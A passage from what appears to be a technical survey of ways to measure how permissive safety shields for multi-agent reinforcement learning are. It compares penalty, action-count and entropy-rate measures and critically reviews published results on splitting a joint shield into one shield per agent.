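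In one example, a robot crosses a small map where a second robot may get in its way. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5. With a limit of 5 moves on average, the best deterministic multi-strategy allows both routes and blocks only one action, a move north from one location. If every action has a weight of 1, the static penalty is 1.

Finding the best multi-strategy is an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. Let y(s, a) be 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it, let ψ(s, a) be the weight of that action, and let x(s) stand for the reward the controller can count on from s. For static penalties and a required reward of at least b, the core of the encoding is:

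- minimise the sum of (1 − y(s, a)) · ψ(s, a) over all controller states and actions, minus x(start)
- x(start) ≥ b
- in each controller state, at least one y(s, a) equals 1
- x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + expected x(next state) + (1 − y(s, a)), for each action in a controller state

The fourth condition limits x(s) to the value of the worst allowed action. Dräger and colleagues first scale the rewards so that no state is worth 1 or more. For a blocked action, the last term adds 1 to the right-hand side, so the condition always holds and does not limit x(s). Environment states have the same condition without that term. Dräger and colleagues also scale every non-zero weight to at least 1, so the x(start) term in the objective only breaks ties. Further variables rule out false solutions in which the play loops forever without collecting the promised reward.

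The problem is NP-hard. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, with penalties as item weights and rewards as item values. But solvers for such problems produce a series of improving solutions, all of them sound, so an engineer short of time can stop early and lose only permissiveness.

Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of systems. The table shows results for the largest version of five of them, using the better-performing solver and both of the paper's speed-ups. The second column gives the time taken to find a single ordinary strategy.

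| System | States | One strategy | Best multi-strategy | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s | 0.01 |
| Phone application | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s | 0.0013 |
| Household energy use | 62,245 | 0.04 s | 12.27 s | 186 |
| Investor | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s | 1 |
| Team formation | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s | 0.890 |

Computing a permissive strategy took about 5 to 300 times as long as computing a single strategy. The number of states predicts the difficulty poorly, partly because each controller action adds a yes-or-no variable. Penalties can be informative within a row but are not comparable between rows, because the weights differ and some penalties are static while others are dynamic. The investor has to buy shares immediately, at a penalty of 1, but can then act freely and still expect 90% of the maximum profit. For household energy use,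 the penalty rose from 52 to 186 when the limit on the probability of selfish behaviour fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Blocking an action some of the time

A randomised multi-strategy chooses the set of allowed actions at random in each state, which can lower the penalty. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, another earns nothing, the required average reward is 0.5, and blocking the second action incurs a penalty of 1. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block the second action, so its penalty is 1. A randomised one can meet the requirement by blocking that action with probability 0.5, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.5.

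Dräger and colleagues use a situation like the dock to show that there may be no best randomised multi-strategy for static penalties. If the multi-strategy blocks "stay" with a small probability ε at each step, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1. The static penalty is ε, which the designer can make as close to 0 as they like, but at exactly 0 the robot could stay forever. A smaller ε does not lower the dynamic penalty. A robot that stays whenever it can waits 1/ε steps on average, with an expected penalty of ε at each step, so the expected total is always 1.

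Randomised multi-strategies can be approximated by allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/100, 1/200 or 1/300. For a sensor network, the coarsest grid reduced the penalty from 2 to 0.38, but the finer grids gave 1.9 and 0.5. The finer grids produce larger problems, and the solver reached its five-minute limit. For the investor, randomisation did not reduce the penalty.

Randomisation does not help a shield with an absolute guarantee when penalties are static. Every set of actions the shield might draw must be safe, so it could always allow the union of these sets, which is also safe and blocks less.

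### Permissiveness against cost

A multi-strategy that also has to limit cost may need to block safe actions because they are slow or high-cost. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) studies games in which the controller must reach a target, and scores each multi-strategy by its worst-case cost and worst-case total penalty. In the paper's example, the lowest cost a multi-strategy can guarantee is 6, which requires a penalty of 12. Most of that penalty comes from blocking one detour. Allowing it reduces the penalty to 2 but raises the worst-case cost to 16. Allowing every action has no penalty, but then the play might never reach the target.

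Neither of the two useful multi-strategies is better on both cost and penalty, so the designer has to choose. Brihaye and Goeminne's algorithm lists all the best combinations of cost and penalty in exponential time. It uses the same translation into sets of allowed moves, but with two weights on each move instead of one. Deciding whether a given pair of limits on cost and penalty is achievable is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the designer decides in advance whether cost or penalty matters more, the corresponding problem is in NP.

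When several players each have their own target, their choices must also be compatible. *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, by Goeminne and Monmege, uses penalties to compare profiles that assign each player one multi-strategy. Every combination of allowed strategies must be an equilibrium, so that no player can gain by deviating alone.

### Scoring the bridge

For the single-lane bridge, suppose the two agents face the same choice at every step and each blocked joint action costs 1. The three shields then have these mean penalties:

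| Shield | Blocked joint actions | Mean penalty | Excess over monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Right of way for agent 1 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Safe against any teammate | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The monolithic shield loses no permissiveness but has a penalty of 1, because the penalty also counts the collision that every safe shield must block. The excess in the last column is the number of joint actions lost to composition.

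Giving agent 2 the right of way also has a penalty of 2, so the two versions tie when compared by penalty, whereas they cannot be compared by inclusion. Different weights can break the tie. If (1, 0) is worth more to the team and blocking it carries a penalty of 5, the total penalty is still 2 when agent 1 has the right of way but rises to 6 when agent 2 has it. Choosing by penalty is better than using a fixed ordering of the action sets, provided the designer knows before training which joint actions are valuable.

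The weights have to be on joint actions, because weights on individual actions only make sense for rectangular shields. Suppose each agent's action 1 has a weight of 1. The shield that gives agent 1 right of way then has a penalty of 1, because it blocks action 1 for agent 2, and the shield that is safe against any teammate has a penalty of 2. The monolithic shield has no sensible penalty. It lets either agent choose 1 as long as the other chooses 0, so it never blocks action 1 for an agent outright. If only outright blocks count, its penalty is 0, the same as having no shield. If every action that it sometimes blocks counts, its penalty is 2, the same as the strictest shield in the table.

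Even for those, such weights can misrepresent the loss. With ten agents that have two actions each, blocking one action for one agent removes 512 of the 1,024 joint actions. Blocking one action for a second agent removes 256 more. Both blocks receive the same penalty if the weights are on individual actions.

### When a stricter shield scores better

On the bridge, the shields do not affect which states the agents reach. When shields do affect this, ranking them by penalty can contradict ranking them by inclusion. Suppose an agent starts at a fork and must choose between a meadow and a ledge, with no way back from either. Every action in the meadow is safe. On the ledge, the agent can walk, wait or jump, and jumping is fatal. The most permissive shield allows both paths and blocks "jump" at every step on the ledge. A stricter shield blocks the path to the ledge and allows everything in the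 meadow.

| Shield | Charge at the fork | Charge per later step, worst run | Average over 100 steps | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Meadow only | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The meadow-only shield allows strictly less, yet its mean penalty is lower. A program that minimises the mean penalty would therefore close the ledge. Raising the weight of the path to the ledge does not change this, because even a single penalty of a million vanishes in the long-run average. With a discounted sum and λ = 0.9, the most permissive shield has a total penalty of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so closing the ledge gives a lower total unless the path's weight is more than 9.

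Static penalties have the same problem. If the ledge consists of ten states with one fatal action each, the most permissive shield has a static penalty of 10. The meadow-only shield has a penalty of 1 at the fork and none on the ledge, because a multi-strategy can allow anything in states the agent never reaches.

The cart on its five-cell track shows a milder form of the error. The monolithic shield blocks "forward" in cell 1, and the worst run stays there, so the mean penalty is 1. The composed shield that certifies only cell 0 blocks "forward" in that cell at every step, so its mean penalty is also 1. The scores are equal even though the composed shield has lost cell 1.

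If C(s) is contained in M(s) in every state, the monolithic shield blocks no more actions than the composed one at any step of a run that both allow, so its penalty on that run is no higher. Its worse mean penalty can only come from runs that the composed shield forbids, like the one along the ledge. On those runs, the monolithic shield is penalized for blocking dangerous actions in places that the composed shield keeps the agent from reaching.

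One remedy is to give weight 0 to every action that the monolithic shield blocks, so that the penalty counts only avoidable blocks. The monolithic shield then always scores 0, and the composed shield for the cart still scores 1. The meadow-only shield has a total penalty of 1, but its mean penalty remains 0 because a loss that occurs only once does not affect the long-run average. This weighting also requires computing the monolithic shield first.

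## Counting and entropy measures

Penalties score a shield by what it blocks, so a shield can score better by keeping the agent away from states where it would have to block a lot. An alternative is to count what the shield allows. It is easy to count the allowed actions in each state, but counting whole runs avoids several distortions, though it takes some matrix algebra.

### Actions per state

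The simplest measure is the average number of allowed joint actions per state. On the single-lane bridge, which has only one state, it is 3 for the monolithic shield, 2 for a right-of-way shield and 1 for the shield that is safe against any teammate. Dividing by the monolithic number gives the fraction kept:

kept(s) = |C(s)| / |M(s)|

where the bars stand for the number of actions in a set. The three shields keep 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The collision (1, 1) belongs to neither set, so it does not affect the result. The fraction equals 1 exactly where composition loses nothing.

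Adalat and colleagues define cardinality permissiveness, a measure that doesn't require the monolithic shield. It is the size of an agent's mask (the set of actions its own shield allows in the current state) divided by the number of actions the agent has available there. If agent 1 has right of way, the measure is 1 for agent 1 and 1/2 for agent 2. If both shields are safe against any teammate, it is 1/2 for each agent.

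This takes little computation even for systems too large for a monolithic shield, but the available actions include unsafe ones, so a value below 1 may involve no permissiveness loss. In the earlier lamp example, only (0, 0) is safe when the lamp is red. If both agents can see the lamp, a composed shield that allows exactly (0, 0) in that case loses no permissiveness, but both agents still score 1/2.

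Averaging over agents also hides how individual restrictions combine. Suppose ten agents each choose 0 or 1, and at most one may choose 1. If a shield lets one particular agent choose 1, that agent scores 1 and the other nine score 1/2, for an average of 0.55. If it lets no agent choose 1, the average is 0.50. The averages are close, but the first shield allows twice as many joint actions as the second. Multiplying the agents' scores gives the right ratio, because the product is the share of all joint actions that the shield allows.

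An average over states also needs a fixed list of states. The composed shield that certifies only cell 0 of the cart's track keeps two of three commands in cell 0 and neither of the two in cell 1. The average fraction of commands it keeps is 2/3 over its own winning region, but 1/3 over the monolithic winning region, where the lost cell counts as zero. The second figure is better because the first ignores the loss of cell 1.

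### Weighting states by visits

An average over all states gives a state the agent never enters the same weight as one it visits constantly. One can instead weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. Dräger and colleagues draw the same distinction between static and dynamic penalties.

The weights depend on both the agent and the shield. Suppose the agent on the cart picks uniformly among the allowed commands, and "forward" in cell 0 moves the cart half the time. Behind the monolithic shield, the cart leaves cell 0 with probability 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 per step and leaves cell 1 with probability 1/2, so it spends three quarters of its time in cell 0. The weighted fraction kept is 3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 0 = 1/2. Behind the composed shield, the cart never leaves cell 0, so the weighted fraction rises to 2/3. This higher figure omits the loss in cell 1 because the composed shield keeps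 the agent out of that cell. The weights should therefore be based on the visits of an agent behind the monolithic shield.

Heck and colleagues use a related measure, the expected share of an agent's choices in the first 50 steps that a shield leaves unchanged. They tested each shield with three agents: a greedy one that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picks actions uniformly at random. The table shows their results for the classical shield, which allows no risk.

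| Model | Greedy agent | Timid agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.116 |
| Power management | 0.771 | 0.981 | 0.798 |
| Drone delivery, small map | 0.207 | 0.554 | 0.722 |
| Drone delivery, large map | 0.160 | 0.987 | 0.762 |

On the large drone map, the same shield allows 16% of one agent's choices and 99% of another's. These shares depend on how often the shield blocks the agent, and a forbidden action that the agent keeps proposing is counted at every step. The shield was not composed from parts, so none of this blocking is permissiveness lost to composition. Measuring that loss this way would require running the same agent behind the monolithic and composed shields and comparing the two shares.

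### Counting whole runs

A blocked action also removes everything the agent could have done afterwards. To include that, one can count sequences of actions. Suppose for now that each joint action has only one possible outcome, and let Nₙ(s) be the number of sequences of n joint actions that the shield allows from state s. The count starts at N₀(s) = 1 and grows by a simple rule:

Nₙ(s) = sum of Nₙ₋₁(t) over all allowed joint actions in s, where t is the state the action leads to

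The same rule can be written with a matrix A, whose entry in row s and column t is the number of allowed joint actions that lead from state s to state t. Multiplying the list of counts for n − 1 steps by A gives the list for n steps.

In the long run, each extra step multiplies the counts by roughly a constant factor λ. To see why, suppose there is a list v of positive numbers, one per state, that A simply stretches, so that Av = λv. We can scale v so that all its entries are at most 1, and then choose a number K large enough that all entries of Kv are at least 1. The initial counts are all 1, so they lie between v and Kv. After n steps, the counts lie between λⁿv and Kλⁿv, and the fixed factor K matters less and less as n grows. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. If some states cannot be reached from others, such a list v may not exist, but the growth still follows the largest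 eigenvalue of the part of A that the agent can reach. The entropy rate of the shield is then

h = limit of (log₂ Nₙ) / n as n grows = log₂ λ

An even random choice among N possibilities has an entropy of log₂ N bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome. For sequences of observations in general, *Synchronizing to the Environment* describes how the total entropy of L observations approaches a straight line E + hL as L grows. The slope h is the entropy rate, measured in bits per step, and E is a constant that the rate does not include.

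On the bridge, A has a single entry, so λ is just the number of allowed joint actions:

| Shield | Allowed joint actions | Sequences of 10 steps | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 3 | 59,049 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 |
| Right of way for one agent | 2 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Safe against any teammate | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When parts of a system do not interact, their entropy rates add because the numbers of sequences multiply. For two separate bridges, the rate is 3.17 bits per step with a monolithic shield and 2 bits per step with two right-of-way shields. The total rate of such a system can be computed from its parts without building the joint matrix.

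### A shield with memory

With only one state, the entropy rate is the action count on a different scale. The two measures come apart when an action affects what the shield allows later. Suppose a pump can rest (0) or run (1), and the monolithic shield always allows both. A composed shield makes the pump rest after every step of running, because one of its components cannot see whether the motor has cooled. The composed shield has two states:

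| Previous action | Allowed now | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

The composed shield keeps 75% of the actions, averaged over the two states. The matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and its largest eigenvalue solves λ² = λ + 1. This gives λ ≈ 1.618 and an entropy rate of about 0.69 bits per step, compared with 1 bit for the monolithic shield. The gap compounds with sequence length. The composed shield allows 144 of the 1,024 possible ten-step sequences, or 14%, and 1.7% of twenty-step sequences.

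When states are weighted by visits, the average fraction kept rises to 0.83 for an agent that picks evenly whenever it has a choice, because it spends two thirds of its time in the state with two options. This agent generates only 0.67 bits of entropy per step, slightly less than the 0.69 the shield permits, because running leads to a step without any choice. An agent that runs about 38% of the time when it has the choice reaches 0.69.

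### What the rate can miss

Removing behaviours never raises the entropy rate. The monolithic shield allows every sequence that the composed shield allows, so the composed shield allows no more sequences of any length n, and their number grows no faster. The mean penalty of Bouyer and colleagues lacks this property, as the fork with the meadow and the ledge showed. If every state can be reached from every other under the monolithic shield, removing even one action strictly lowers the entropy rate.

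Without that condition, a shield can lose permissiveness while the entropy rate stays the same. Suppose the meadow offers three safe actions at every step, and the ledge offers two, "walk" and "wait". After the fork, an agent has 3ⁿ⁻¹ sequences in the meadow and 2ⁿ⁻¹ on the ledge. The sum grows like the larger term, so the rate is 1.58 bits per step whether or not the shield closes the ledge. If the shield closed the meadow instead, the rate would fall to 1 bit per step.

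The rate also ignores losses that happen only once. If a machine has 1,000 safe configurations at start-up and the composed shield allows only one, the agent loses about 10 bits in total but nothing per step in the limit. The problem is more serious when every run finishes in a final state where nothing more can happen, because the rate is then 0 for every shield.

For such tasks, log₂ Nₙ at the actual episode length n is the better measure. In the fork example with ten steps, the monolithic shield allows 19,683 + 512 = 20,195 sequences and the meadow-only shield allows 19,683, so the loss is small but nonzero.

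Counting behaviours does not measure their value. Both right-of-way shields have a rate of 1 bit, even if the team earns far more from (1, 0) than from (0, 1). For much the same reason, Adalat and colleagues do not train for larger masks. The count also depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. Replacing one "run" command with five nearly identical speeds increases the rate without giving the agent much more freedom.

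### Keeping the environment's moves out

Counting each possible outcome of an action as a separate behaviour can overstate how much choice a shield leaves the agent. For the cart's monolithic shield, this count gives a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), because "forward" in cell 0 can end in either cell. The largest eigenvalue is 3.41, which gives 1.77 bits per step. An agent with three commands can make at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of choices per step, so the excess comes from the uncertain outcomes of moving on ice.

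The lamp example shows this more clearly. Each colour leaves only one safe joint action, so the agents have no freedom, yet the sequence of colours adds 1 bit per step. If the measure counts the environment's moves, a shield can score well by sending agents into a noisy part of the environment.

One remedy is to count only the agent's actions and assume the least favourable outcomes:

Nₙ(s) = sum, over all allowed actions in s, of the smallest Nₙ₋₁(t) among the action's possible outcomes t

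This is the smallest number of action sequences that the shield allows under any fixed way for the environment to respond. It fits the safety game, which has no probabilities. If the probabilities are known, one can instead average over the outcomes. The average has to be taken in bits. With Vₙ(s) for the number of bits available in n steps, the rule becomes

Vₙ(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all allowed actions in s, of 2 to the power of the average Vₙ₋₁(t)

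If every action has a single outcome, both rules reduce to the original count. In both, removing an action can only lower the result. For the cart, they give these rates in bits per step:

| Way of counting | Monolithic shield | Composed shield, cell 0 only |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome counts as a behaviour | 1.77 | 1 |
| Actions only, least favourable outcomes | 1.39 | 1 |
| Actions only, "forward" in cell 0 works half the time | 1.46 | 1 |

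Counting outcomes nearly doubles the apparent loss, from 0.39 to 0.77 bits per step.

### Random policies under a safety rule

Separate research also combines entropy with safety, but it measures how unpredictable a single policy is. The usual motive is security, since an attacker can intercept a patrol robot whose route is easy to guess.

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, work with Markov decision processes, which are models where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The task is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter a red cell and eventually stay at the target". The problem is:

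- maximise the total entropy of the sequence of states
- subject to completing the task with probability at least β

The total entropy is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the uncertainty about the next state. Choosing evenly in each state does not always maximise it. In one example, the first action ends the run and the second leads to another choice between two endings. Even choices give the three paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Taking the second action with probability 2/3 and then choosing evenly makes all three paths equally likely and gives 1.58 bits.

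A maximum total entropy may not exist, as another example from Savas and colleagues shows. The example is similar to the robot at the dock. If the robot leaves with probability δ at each step, the total entropy is 2 bits for δ = 1/2, 4.7 bits for δ = 1/10 and 8.1 bits for δ = 1/100, and it keeps growing as δ shrinks. At δ = 0, the robot never leaves and the entropy drops to 0. Savas and colleagues deal with this by limiting the expected time to finish the task.

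One experiment comes close to measuring permissiveness. An agent had to cross a grid while avoiding red cells, and four further versions added more and more places to visit on the way. The expected time could not exceed 33 steps in any version. The highest achievable entropy fell as the requirements grew. Moves on this grid always succeeded, so all of the entropy came from the agent's own choices.

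For systems that never stop, the total entropy is usually infinite. Chen, Li and Yin (2022) therefore maximise the entropy rate among all policies that complete the task with probability 1, in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*. For a policy that visits each state with a fixed long-run frequency, the rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, weighted by those frequencies. They point out that a policy with finite total entropy must eventually become completely predictable, which is undesirable for a patrol. Their algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time.

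Both formulations include the environment's randomness. That makes sense for hiding a route, since an observer cannot predict a gust of wind either, but it would distort a measure of freedom. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, separate the two. In their setting, parts of the environment are random and parts are adversarial. The problem is to find a policy that meets three conditions within a fixed number of steps, whatever the adversarial part does:

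- a hard constraint, which must hold with probability 1
- a soft constraint, which must hold with probability at least p
- a causal entropy of at least h

Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty about each of the agent's actions, given everything that has happened so far:

H = sum over t of H(action t, given all states up to t and all earlier actions)

Random or hostile moves affect which choices the agent can make, but they add no entropy themselves. In the paper's motivating example, a test drone must never collide with the drone it is testing, must visit four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8, and should otherwise be as unpredictable as possible. To enforce the hard constraint (no collisions, in this example), the algorithm begins with the same elimination that produces a shield's winning region.

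The entropy of a policy is easy to confuse with the entropy rate of a shield because the second limits the first. If each action has one outcome, no policy behind a shield can have a higher entropy rate than the shield, and the most random policy matches it. But a trained agent that always waits has an entropy of 0 behind even the most permissive shield. A task requirement also lowers the entropy of the best policy without changing what the shield allows.

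Several agents may need to coordinate to reach the shield's rate. On the bridge, they use all 1.58 bits of the monolithic shield only if they choose each of the three safe joint actions a third of the time. Agents that randomise independently cannot do this without sometimes choosing (1, 1). They can safely reach at most 1 bit, the rate of a right-of-way shield, so they lose 0.58 bits by acting independently.

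Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use entropy to design controllers, and Chen and colleagues mention its use as an exploration bonus in reinforcement learning. Comparing composed shields by their entropy rates is a proposed use, not an established one. Published evaluations of shields use simpler counts or the reward that agents earn. The table compares the entropy rate with the other measures.

| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
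|---|---|---|
| Average fraction kept | How much choice does composition remove per state? | Treats rarely visited states like common ones |
| Cardinality permissiveness | How much of its own action set does one agent keep? | Counts unavoidable blocks and ignores how masks combine |
| Visit-weighted fraction kept | How much choice is lost where a given agent goes? | Changes with the agent |
| Share of choices let through | How often does the shield overrule a given agent? | Mostly reflects how cautious the agent is |
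| Mean penalty | How much does the shield block per step in the worst run? | Can favour a stricter shield |
| Entropy rate | How fast does the number of allowed behaviours grow? | Misses one-off losses and losses in slower-growing regions |
| log₂ of the number of sequences in an episode | How many behaviours remain in a task of fixed length? | Ignores what the behaviours are worth |
| Highest entropy of a safe policy | How unpredictable can an agent be while doing its task? | Depends on the task as well as the shield |

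## Splitting a joint shield into one shield per agent

The splitting algorithm that Melcer and colleagues published in 2022 turns a finished monolithic shield into one shield per agent, so the monolithic and split versions can always be compared. The monolithic shield must still be synthesized first. In their gridworld, this took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting took less than 30 seconds. Splitting removes the agents' need to communicate at run time.

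### Growing a rectangle one action at a time

The algorithm handles each shield state separately, together with each observation that can occur there:

1. Pick any joint action that the monolithic shield allows. Each agent's part of it becomes that agent's only allowed action.
2. Go through the agents in turn, and through each agent's remaining actions.
3. For each of these actions, list the joint actions it would add, by combining it with everything the other agents may currently do.
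4. Allow the action if all these joint actions are safe and the agents could still work out the next shield state from their next observation. Otherwise, reject it.

The last step keeps the allowed joint actions rectangular and the shield state identifiable, but it reduces permissiveness, as described earlier. One pass is enough because the agents' sets only grow, so whatever ruled out an action the first time would rule it out again.

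The result depends on the starting joint action. Suppose two robots carry a tray, and each can stand still (0), walk slowly (1) or walk fast (2). They must both stand still or both walk, but they can walk at different speeds. The safe joint actions are then (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2).

| Action considered | Start from (0, 0) | Start from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, first alternative | 1: no, (1, 0) is unsafe | 0: no, (0, 1) is unsafe |
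| Robot 1, second alternative | 2: no, (2, 0) is unsafe | 2: yes, (2, 1) is safe |
| Robot 2, first alternative | 1: no, (0, 1) is unsafe | 0: no, (1, 0) is unsafe |
| Robot 2, second alternative | 2: no, (0, 2) is unsafe | 2: yes, (1, 2) and (2, 2) are safe |
| Safe pairs kept | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With the first start, the robots can never move the tray. If each robot had four walking speeds instead of two, that start would keep 1 of 17 safe pairs.

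The order of the agents can matter too. On the single-lane bridge, if the algorithm starts from (0, 0), the agent it processes first gets the right of way. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the agents at random, which spreads the advantage over different states but does not prevent a bad start. Comparing whole rectangles prevents a bad start. Yang and Yoshida choose a rectangle with the most joint actions, which for the tray always keeps four pairs. Adalat and colleagues break ties with a ranking that leads to the same choice.

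The per-agent shields are together maximally permissive if the monolithic shield is rectangular and unambiguous. Each safe action of one agent is then safe with every safe action of the others, so the algorithm accepts them all and its arbitrary choices make no difference. For other monolithic shields, Melcer and colleagues guarantee only that at least one joint action remains in every state.

They call a shield "maximally permissive" if no other shield allows strictly more. Both results for the tray are maximally permissive among shields that let the agents choose independently, although one keeps four times as many pairs as the other.

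### Actions kept and actions blocked

Melcer and colleagues counted the allowed joint actions before and after splitting the joint shield in two domains, each with two agents. In the gridworld, the agents must not collide. In the momentum domain, they move with inertia on an open grid and must not collide or get more than 10 units apart in either direction. Each agent has five actions, so there are 25 joint actions.

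| Average per shield state | Gridworld | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the monolithic shield | 23.30 | 21.67 |
| Allowed after splitting | 22.07 | 20.81 |
| Share of allowed actions kept | 95% | 96% |
| Blocked by the monolithic shield | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| Blocked after splitting | 2.93 | 4.19 |
| Increase in blocked actions | 72% | 26% |

In the gridworld, the split shield blocks 72% more actions than safety requires. Melcer and colleagues call it "not much more restrictive", which fits the share of actions kept, but any reasonable shield keeps a large share because most joint actions are harmless in most states. The share kept is nearly the same in both domains, while the increase in blocked actions is almost three times as large in the gridworld.

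These averages count every shield state equally, however often the agents visit it. In the gridworld, the loss occurs where the agents are close together. Suppose they stand two cells apart in the same row. The only unsafe joint action is for both to move into the cell between them, so the monolithic shield allows 24 of the 25 joint actions. The split shield has to block that move for one agent whatever the other does, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20 joint actions, or 83% of the safe ones.

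If the agents are diagonal neighbours, they can collide in two cells, and the monolithic shield allows 23 joint actions. The split shield keeps 16 of these if each agent gives up one move and 15 if one agent gives up both, so it keeps at most 70%. Agents that have to pass each other in a corridor will often be in such states, so the 95% average overstates the share of actions they keep, while it understates the share for agents that rarely meet.

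### Returns in the gridworld

To test whether the lost actions matter for learning, Melcer and colleagues trained pairs of agents on four maps. The agents either started at fixed positions and had to swap places, or started at random positions and had to reach their goals. Each agent earned 100 points once both had arrived, and lost 1 point per ordinary step and 10 for hitting a wall. The agents learned independently, each with a table of action values, for 2.5 million steps. Each setting was run 10 times with different random seeds.

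The table shows the average return in testing with its standard error. The last column is the difference divided by its standard error, which is √(a² + b²) for two averages with standard errors a and b. In a single comparison, values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Starts | Map | Monolithic | Split | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
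| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | −7.0 | −1.2 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | −5.0 | −2.9 |

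Melcer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of shield perform comparably and that the best result is generally within the margin of error, but the table is better evidence for a small average loss from splitting than for no loss. Averaged over all eight settings, the split shield does 2.5 points worse, with a standard error of 1.0. Neither shield wins on every map. Four of the eight differences exceed two standard errors, though none of the four would pass a strict correction for eight comparisons. The split shield did worse in the two largest of these, on Pentagon and SUNY with random starts.

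The whole loss on Pentagon could come from one or two runs that went badly wrong, rather than from a small reduction in every run. The split shield's standard errors there are 3.5 and 5.8, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for the monolithic shield, so its runs differed far more from one another.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) repeated the experiment with 50 runs per setting in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. They tested the agents without random exploratory moves and discounted the returns, so the numbers are lower and can't be compared with those above. On Pentagon with random starts, the 2022 split shield was again behind, at 32.4 ± 1.9 against 39.6 ± 2.8 for the joint shield. The gap on SUNY with random starts disappeared (11.9 ± 2.5 against 10.6 ± 2.4). On SUNY with fixed starts, the split shield was again ahead,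 at 24.4 ± 0.4 against 22.6 ± 0.3. Calling the two shields "comparable" is therefore fair as an average over maps, but splitting seems to hurt on one map and help on another.

### A stricter shield with higher returns

In the momentum domain, one agent has to move from 9 units above and to the left of the other to 9 units below and to the right. Melcer and colleagues trained small neural networks on two versions of this task. In one, the agents observe relative positions and velocities. In the other, they observe only positions and have no memory, so they cannot tell how fast they are moving relative to each other. The shield receives only positions in both versions, but it infers the velocity from successive ones.

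| Agents observe | Starts | Runs | Monolithic | Split | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | Fixed | 10 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 |
| Positions and velocities | Random | 10 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| Positions only | Fixed | 50 | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 |
| Positions only | Random | 50 | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 |

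When the agents observe everything, the two shields perform equally well. When they observe only positions, the stricter shield outperforms the other by 11.9 points (1.9 standard errors) in one comparison and 9.7 points (4.4 standard errors) in the second. The second difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Melcer and colleagues (2024) suggest that consistency could explain why a split shield performs about as well as a monolithic one. Whether a monolithic shield allows an agent's action can depend on what its teammate chose in the same step. An agent that learns independently can't see that choice, so the same action in the same situation is sometimes allowed and sometimes not. A split shield removes this source of inconsistency, but some inconsistency remains in the position-only task because the shield's decisions still depend on a velocity that the agent can't see.

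Another possible explanation is that the shield contributes information the agent lacks. It tracks the velocity and uses it when it intervenes, so a shield that intervenes more often may contribute more of this information. A test with swapped shields fits this explanation. With random starts, agents trained behind the split shield scored only 71.8 when tested behind the monolithic one, about the same as agents trained behind the monolithic shield. Their advantage therefore depended on still having the split shield during testing.

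Later experiments have not clearly reproduced this advantage. In a first short report on their later method, Melcer and colleagues used 10 runs and a setup as close as possible to the original. The 2022 split shield scored 83.1 and the monolithic one 81.3. In the 50-run repeat with discounted returns, the monolithic shield scored slightly higher with random starts (29.7 ± 3.8 against 26.0 ± 3.2), and nearly all variants scored 33.6 with fixed starts. The original lead probably depended on some detail of the training or testing setup.

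### Agents with different observations

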